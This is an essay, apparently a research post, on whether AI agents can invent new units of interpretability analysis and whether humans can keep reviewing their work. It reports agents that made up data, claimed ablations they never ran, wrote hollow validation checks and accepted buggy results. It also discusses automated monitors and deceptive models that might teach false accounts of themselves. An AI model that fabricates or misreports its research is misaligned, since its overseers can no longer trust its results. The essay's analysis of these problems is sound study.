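The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which for two scores $c_1$ and $c_2$ is $\sqrt{c_1 c_2}$. Suppose one method closes 64 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 per cent on another, while a second method closes 25 per cent on both. The first method has the higher ordinary average (0.325 against 0.25), but the second has the higher geometric mean (0.25 against 0.08). Agents that optimised for the ordinary average could have ended up with methods whose performance was much more uneven across benchmarks. The number of benchmarks also mattered, because methods tuned on only one did not generalise.

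Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Luck also inflated the agents' result, which was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and humans refine them.

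In another of their experiments, thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. Expert guidance seems to add little once there is a good metric. But every run began with a review of the human literature, and most agents stayed close to it. On flattering agreement, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, which builds on published work.

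No comparable metric exists for judging kinds of unit, because reconstruction error and circuit size can both mislead. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that humans and agents can both miss the same systematic errors on them and become wrongly confident. Deciding what units a network is made of seems closer to those tasks than to a benchmark for deception.

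### Supplying a rival

Mechanist's distinction between facts and beliefs came from human research on theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think. A simpler explanation fits some of its results. The false answer always appears in the prompt, so the model can report James's belief by copying that answer, but must avoid copying it to state the fact. The three heads that matter for facts might therefore suppress copying and have nothing to do with belief. When the agents removed those heads, accuracy on James's belief rose to 1.00 and accuracy on the facts fell to 0.21, as expected if the model now copied almost every time.

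The layer 4 head fits this explanation less well. If it did the copying, removing it should have raised accuracy on the facts, but accuracy fell slightly, from 0.78 in the intact model to 0.71. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without saying that anyone believes the final is there could separate the two explanations. If removing the three heads still makes the model answer "Los Angeles", they aren't specific to belief. The controls that Wang and colleagues describe, which remove random heads or random weights, can't distinguish between the explanations. The extra test would have taken very little work, but someone first had to think of copying as a rival explanation.

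Mechanist also lacked methods for some rival kinds of unit. Its 32 methods include SAEs, probes and several ways to find circuits, but not block-sparse featurizers or parameter decomposition. It might have come across both in its database, which includes Goodfire's research posts.

Agents can suggest reasonable hypotheses, at least at the start. The researchers who graded the agents for Kirgis and colleagues noted that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. But one of the graders, David Africa, observed that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

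Chen and colleagues found that agents depart from known approaches more often when the task requires it. In two further experiments, a language model rejected any proposal that it judged insufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for flattering agreement and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. The novel methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in a separate behavioural audit one did much better and the other did worse. So agents may stick to known approaches partly because nothing rewards them for trying new ones. However, a language model gave the novelty scores, and a new training method is a much smaller departure than a new kind of unit.

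The closest thing to a counterexample comes from a one-day hackathon at Goodfire, where the team used Silico, the research agent that the company sells. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that one team member invented a new type of featurizer, a method for turning activations into units. He described the day's work in general as autonomous research steered by very talented humans, but he didn't say who had the idea for the featurizer or what it does.

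A new featurizer isn't necessarily a new kind of unit. The three versions of the BSF all use the same kind, but moving from an SAE to a BSF changed the kind. If the employee thought of a change like that and Silico programmed it, the hackathon is an example of the usual division of labour. If Silico suggested it in response to a vague request, agents can already propose new kinds of unit. Silico keeps a detailed record of each experiment, so the logs could probably settle who suggested it. Without them, the example doesn't support either view.

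### Deciding when to stop

An agent can use a known concept to check whether it has succeeded. Goodfire tested an early version of Scribe, the research agent it used before Silico, by asking it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. It gave Scribe Evo 2, an SAE, the genome of the bacterium *E. coli* and some example code. Scribe found feature 2812, which is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in a preprint, which may have helped Scribe if it was in the training data of Scribe's underlying model. Even if it didn't help, humans had supplied SAE features as the kind of unit to study, and biologists had already marked where these genes are on the genome.

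When there is no known answer to match, an agent has to judge for itself whether a result is finished. Goodfire found that its agents tended to be too optimistic. The agents called an F1 score of 0.5 a meaningful signal and accepted a suspicious accuracy of 100 per cent that came from a bug. Some made up data when they could not get real data.

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested gave up on good ideas too early. Each had six days and $3,000 for model use. They handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments on rented processors. One agent planned to spend about two days comparing three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Neither agent spent even half its model budget. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. The original authors gave the papers scores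 of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Having to submit a paper, rather than report that they had failed, may also have pushed the agents towards negative conclusions. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used its whole budget in just over two days, but most of the other problems recurred. Telling agents to be more sceptical would help with the optimism that Goodfire saw, but might make these early rejections worse.

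Chenhao Tan thinks research agents lack what he calls meta-knowledge, such as an understanding of what a validation is for. In one of his examples, an agent's code for validating a circuit only checked whether a component was on a list the agent had been given. Other agents claimed to have run ablations that did not appear in their code. In response, his group built MechEvalAgent, which reruns another agent's experiments and compares that agent's claims with its code. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) explains that a separate agent checks the reruns for invented results, and that strict limits on file access stop MechEvalAgent from altering the work under review. Tan admits that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator.

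Goodfire tries to make up for such gaps by writing its researchers' judgement into Silico. Balsam says that they wrote every skill and prompt by hand, and that users tell them Silico has much better research taste than other tools. He hopes to measure the difference but gave no figures. He also thinks that people still have to know when to follow a lead and when to drop it. Even an experiment that runs unsupervised for two days can therefore depend on human judgement, because people wrote the instructions Silico follows.

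### Unable, or seldom asked?

Agents have not clearly proposed a new kind of unit, perhaps because they can't, or perhaps because people seldom ask them to. The requests to Mechanist and Scribe support the second explanation, since existing kinds of unit could meet them. Mechanist's database also helps it look for combinations of methods, model parts and tasks that few people have studied, which is a good way to find new results but is unlikely to yield a new method or part. Evidence for the first explanation comes from Kirgis and colleagues, who asked for original research and told their agents to explore before writing, but found that the agents still settled too early. However, neither of their questions called for a new kind of unit.

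An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding a kind of unit that humans already use, most obviously the manifold. Researchers would remove block-sparse featurizers from the agent's tools, block papers about manifolds and see whether the agent proposed something similar. But recent models were probably trained on text about the circle of weekdays. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* ran on a model that could reproduce a published circuit from memory. An older model might lack this knowledge of manifolds, but its failure to propose them would be weak evidence about current models.

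It would be cleaner to invent a kind, keep it secret and build artificial data from it, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did with features. For example, the direction of every concept could turn depending on the context:

$$x = \sum_i c_i R_s d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the basic direction of concept $i$, $c_i$ is its strength and $R_s$ is a rotation that depends on the context $s$. With 100 concepts and five contexts, an SAE could describe the data with 500 features, one for each concept in each context. The SAE might reconstruct the data well, so the agent would have to notice the pattern in the 500 features to find the shorter description, which has 100 directions and five rotations.

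This kind of unit makes a prediction that separate features don't. Suppose the space has 30 dimensions and researchers introduce a sixth context. Once the agent has seen 30 concepts with independent directions in that context, it can work out the new rotation and predict the directions of the other 70. Researchers can therefore check whether the agent has found the pattern without judging its choice of words.

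Three groups of agents would receive the same data and tools. The first would get only a request to explain the data. The second would also get a warning that the known kinds of unit may be wrong, and a request to propose and test others. The third would get a description of the hidden kind of unit, to check that agents can do the rest of the work.

| Ordinary request | Request for new kinds | Kind supplied | Most likely explanation |
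|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Succeed | Succeed | Agents can propose kinds but seldom hear the request |
| Fail | Fail | Succeed | Agents struggle to propose kinds |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | The task is too hard for other reasons |
| Succeed | Succeed | Succeed | Agents propose kinds without prompting |

A fourth group of agents should be asked to find new kinds in data that contains only ordinary features. Any new kind they report is a false alarm. Without this check, an agent that always claims to find something new would look creative.

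Even if none of 20 agents succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. A much lower rate might be enough in practice, because agents are cheap to run. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour in model fees for each agent. At that price, 100 runs of 48 hours would cost about $19,000, and a success rate of 1 per cent would produce one correct proposal on average, which someone would have to pick out from the other 99. For the artificial data, the prediction about the sixth context could identify the correct one automatically. For a real network, researchers would have to decide which predictions a good kind of unit ought to make.

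Human researchers should attempt the same task with the same tools and several days to work on it, because the hidden kind might be so unnatural that hardly anyone would think of it. In that case, the agents' failure would not show that the work depends on humans.

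## How long can this division of labour last?

Humans still propose the kinds of unit, and as agents test them faster, human work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose a research cycle takes 24 weeks. People spend 4 weeks proposing a kind of unit and turning it into a measurable claim, and 20 weeks testing it. If agents test 20 times faster than people, the cycle takes 5 weeks. If they test 1,000 times faster, it shortens by less than one more week.

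With $C$ weeks of conceptual work and $T$ weeks of testing, agents that test $s$ times faster speed up the whole cycle by a factor of

$$\frac{C + T}{C + T/s + R}$$

Here $R$ is the number of weeks that people spend reviewing the agents' results, which the old cycle didn't need. Without review, the factor can't exceed 24/4 = 6, however fast the tests become. One week of review lowers that limit to 24/5 = 4.8.

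Under Amdahl's law in computer science, the steps that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports two examples from inside the company. Human code review became a bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

Fast tests can raise the ceiling if they also speed up the conceptual work. Suppose a researcher spends the 4 weeks on four ideas, one week each, and three of them are weak. If an agent can run a rough test overnight after the researcher's first day on each idea, the researcher can drop each weak idea after one day and spend five days on the good one. The work then takes 1.6 working weeks instead of 4.

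This division of labour works only if an idea is precise enough to test after a day and the test is reliable. New kinds of unit often meet neither condition. Nobody could test SAE features before someone had designed and trained an SAE, and neurons did badly in early comparisons because of how researchers measured them. A rough test that is right 90 per cent of the time will still reject one sound idea in ten, and if nobody returns to that idea, the mistake could waste more time than all the quick rejections save.

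The table gives times in weeks. The ceiling is the speed-up that would result if the agents' part took no time. The last row assumes that agents also do the conceptual work 20 times faster.

| Arrangement | Conceptual work | Testing | Review | Total | Speed-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans do everything | 4 | 20 | 0 | 24 | 1 | – |
| Agents test | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| Agents test, humans review | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4.8 |
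| The same, with weak ideas dropped early | 1.6 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Agents propose and test, humans review | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 10.9 | 24 |

These durations are invented, but in any cycle where testing speeds up and the human steps don't, pressure will grow to hand the proposing, and then the reviewing, to AI agents.

### Agents propose kinds as well

Agents have already taken over much of the thinking in projects where humans chose the question. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents running on Claude studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at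 a cost of roughly $18,000. They designed every experiment, but humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose a research direction. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51 per cent of the time. It preferred those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

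The researcher had gone wrong at every one of these moments, which favoured the models. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat researchers overall only if more than about 68 per cent of the researchers' decisions were detours. Choosing the next step in an existing investigation is also a much smaller task than proposing a new kind of unit.

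Anthropic answers this sort of doubt by arguing that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. Anthropic also thinks AI systems may eventually acquire research taste, just as they learned to explain jokes, an ability which they once lacked.

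Inventing some kinds of unit is more like incremental work than like inventing the Transformer. An agent that noticed that SAE features cut a loop into pieces could plausibly arrive at block-sparse featurizers by trying variations on the SAE. A kind that required unfamiliar mathematics would be harder to reach that way. So if agents start to propose kinds, their early proposals will probably be variations on existing ones, and people may disagree about when a variation becomes a new kind.

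### Humans can no longer review the results

People could keep proposing kinds and still lose the ability to check what agents report about them. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire wants users of its research agent Silico to feel like a lead researcher with a hundred graduate students. In a 40-hour week, that researcher would have 24 minutes for each student. In August 2026, Silico's monthly subscription covered five to ten autonomous experiments a week, so a user working the same hours would have four to eight hours for each, enough to read the code.

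Anthropic already runs too many agents for people to read their work this way. About 30,000 of them worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. If each decision took ten seconds to check, checking them all would take more than 17,000 people working full time. Automatic monitors do the checking instead. One system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These monitors look for dangerous behaviour, whereas a similar filter for research results would have to recognise bad science, such as a control that doesn't test the claim. Agents have often failed to notice such flaws in their own work.

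Reviewers can check a random sample, which works well for common errors. If one result in ten is wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain several wrong results, but if only one in 1,000 is wrong, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the sample will contain none. Sampling also doesn't help if the reviewer can't recognise an error when reading it.

Human review could become ineffective long before people stop doing it. Typical Anthropic engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so a reviewer with the same number of hours could spend only an eighth as much time on each line. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have lost track of their own work. An interpretability team in that position might still sign off every conclusion about a kind of unit, but others could no longer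 take its approval as evidence that anyone had checked.

### The best units are ones humans cannot grasp

Agents might also find units that predict a network's behaviour very well but make no sense to people. People might not understand a particular unit, such as a direction for something no human has named, or the kind of unit might be so complicated that people can follow the formula but not reason with it.

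*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach people their concepts. Here the agent is the model under study, and it explains itself over a long conversation. It works out what the person knows and where they are confused, adjusts its explanations to fit, and offers help without waiting for the right question. The person gradually learns to anticipate what the model will do. The paper contrasts this with inspective interpretability, which examines a network's internals without its cooperation and includes all the methods discussed so far.

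Kim and colleagues' main example builds on work by Schut and colleagues, who used AlphaZero to teach chess grandmasters concepts that were new to them. They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It would then choose puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone, name the new concept, and answer questions about it. Another technique adds a word to a language model's vocabulary for one of the model's own concepts, such as "machine good" for an answer the model rates highly. People can then discuss the concept before they fully understand it.

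Kim and colleagues admit that the method depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could teach a false account of itself or leave out what matters, so they think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work such as searching for hidden goals. Even with an honest model, conversation is an inefficient way to build a complete explanation.

They suggest that researchers could combine the two approaches by questioning a model while disabling or amplifying its parts, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes it didn't choose. This might catch a model that lies clumsily, but researchers need to understand the parts themselves to notice a contradiction, and they won't be able to if the best units are too hard for them to understand.

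It's easier to check whether the pupil has learned something than whether the model teaching them was honest. After the lessons, someone other than the model could choose new texts and ask the pupil to predict what happens when researchers remove a unit or steer with it. Good predictions would show that the pupil has learned something true about the unit, whatever the model's motives, but not that the model had mentioned every important unit. Kim and colleagues also point out that the pupil's replies shape the lesson. Two people may receive quite different explanations, so comparing teaching methods would take many pupils.

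### What the measures of pace measure

How soon any of this happens depends on how quickly agents improve at research. Forecasts have long focused on the parts of research that are easiest to hand over. The researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) described six areas of work, from creating hypotheses to analysing results, but all of them focused on software engineering when they predicted what AI would automate.

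The most detailed recent measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). By this measure, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and sorted them into a tree with 542 entries. Claude studied how people and AI had carried out each task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 to 5.

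The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). At level 4, "leads", the AI completes most of a task after a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves. Claude could therefore be rated as leading all the work even if humans proposed every new kind of unit. Only at level 5 would an AI also identify the problem, and Anthropic found no work at that level. If the index kept gaining 25 points every six months, it would reach 100 per cent in early 2028, but even then agents might not have proposed a single new kind of unit.

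Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that a list of tasks drawn from human work would miss progress that AI systems make in other ways. An agent that found new units of analysis without doing anything like a human research project might not show up in the index.

OpenAI's milestones have a similar limit. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Such an intern fits the present division of labour. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI's next target is to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. That system might have to propose new kinds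 of unit, but a target date isn't evidence that it will.

The newest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

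METR found that AI helps Anthropic's researchers mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it will soon make larger contributions of its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish notes that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone. We would expect roughly this if agents do the experiments while people supply the main ideas.

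In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already pointed out that people use AI for low-value tasks that they would otherwise have skipped. Amdahl's law can also reconcile large individual gains with a modest overall one. If 55 per cent of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the whole would go only twice as fast. The comparison is rough because the employees' baseline was having no AI, while METR's was the company's earlier pace, when it already had some.

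Others doubt that research has sped up much. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the unreleased models that METR examined rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though he accepts that someone could argue this from released models alone. But METR's estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores, which covers easily verified tasks. Those scores could rise faster while performance on real research stays flat, so METR's result doesn't settle Naam's objection.

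Forecasts for the next few years differ just as widely. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, less than a year away. Anthropic thinks the near future is more likely to be an extension of the present, with AI doing much of the development while humans set directions and judge results. Neither forecast gives a date for agents proposing new units. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion.

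### Should humans keep a role that agents could fill?

Suppose agents become better than people at proposing units, at judging them, or at both. There may still be reasons to keep people involved.

One reason the division may last is that the explanations are for people. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), wants to judge an explanation by whether it lets an expert notice that something is wrong. In one example, a medical model links a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common in that age group. The doctor sees this explanation and knows the patient belongs to a smaller group in which the link doesn't hold. An explanation in units that only agents understood would not have helped the doctor, even if it predicted the model's answers perfectly.

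But another of his examples shows that human judges need checking too. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. Barez imagines an explanation showing that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, and he treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't cause breathlessness, and long flights raise the risk of a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal. Barez wants experts' corrections to change the model permanently, so this one would make the model more dangerous for future patients unless a later check caught the mistake.

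Human judgement matters especially when the results decide what a company may do next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on the capability of their models, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal and argues that, while alignment remains uncertain, companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If agents proposed the units, tested them and decided whether the understanding was good enough, a company would be relying on AI systems to certify that it understands AI systems. The model being studied might also be the one running the tests, since Silico's agents run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

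People may also need to keep proposing units of analysis to judge them well. Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent found that the agent doesn't replace expertise, because workers who understand their field get more good work out of it. Researchers who only approved proposals from other people or an agent might slowly lose the understanding they need to judge them. This is a guess, but the loss would be hard to reverse.

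One argument against having humans propose units is that they slow the research down. In the table, having AI agents propose the units instead cuts the cycle from 3.6 weeks to 2.2, and most of the remaining time is testing and review. Slower research is also a safety risk. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic's models now change as much in 24 weeks as they used to in 48, so an interpretability team that kept to its old pace would fall further behind the models it studies. People may also reject a good unit because they have no word for anything like it.

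There is little reason to reserve proposals for humans, since a good test doesn't depend on who made the proposal, and people can go on making their own. The case for human judges is stronger, because someone has to decide what an explanation is for and answer for the consequences of relying on it. But a human judge who can no longer catch errors slows the work down without providing any protection.

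### Signs that the arrangement is ending

To detect whether agents are taking over the job of proposing units, researchers could give people and agents the same unexplained results and ask both to suggest kinds of unit. A third party would test the suggestions without knowing who had made them. An agent might beat the people once by luck or by recalling a human paper, but neither would easily explain repeated wins with kinds of unit that nobody had published. Laboratories could also record who first suggested each kind of unit they study.

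Timesheets could show that review is becoming rushed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and whether oversight keeps pace with the work. An interpretability team could record the hours its members spend on proposals and the minutes they spend reviewing each result. If agents produce ten times as many results and the reviewers' total hours stay the same, the average review time per result falls to a tenth of what it was.

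Review time alone doesn't show whether reviewers are catching errors, because people who approve everything look the same as people who review excellent work. To tell them apart, a team could plant known errors in the agents' reports, such as a missing control or an experiment that never ran. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted errors one year and 20 of 50 the next, humans would be losing their ability to check the work, even if they still signed every report.

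If a unit were beyond human understanding, agents would predict its effects better than people could. Researchers could test this by giving people and agents the same description of a unit, asking both what will happen when it is removed, and repeating the test after the people have had lessons of the sort that Kim and colleagues propose. If the people then predict as well as the agents, the unit was only unfamiliar. If agents keep predicting correctly and well-taught people still have to guess, researchers will have to choose between a worse unit that they understand and a better one that they have to trust without understanding.
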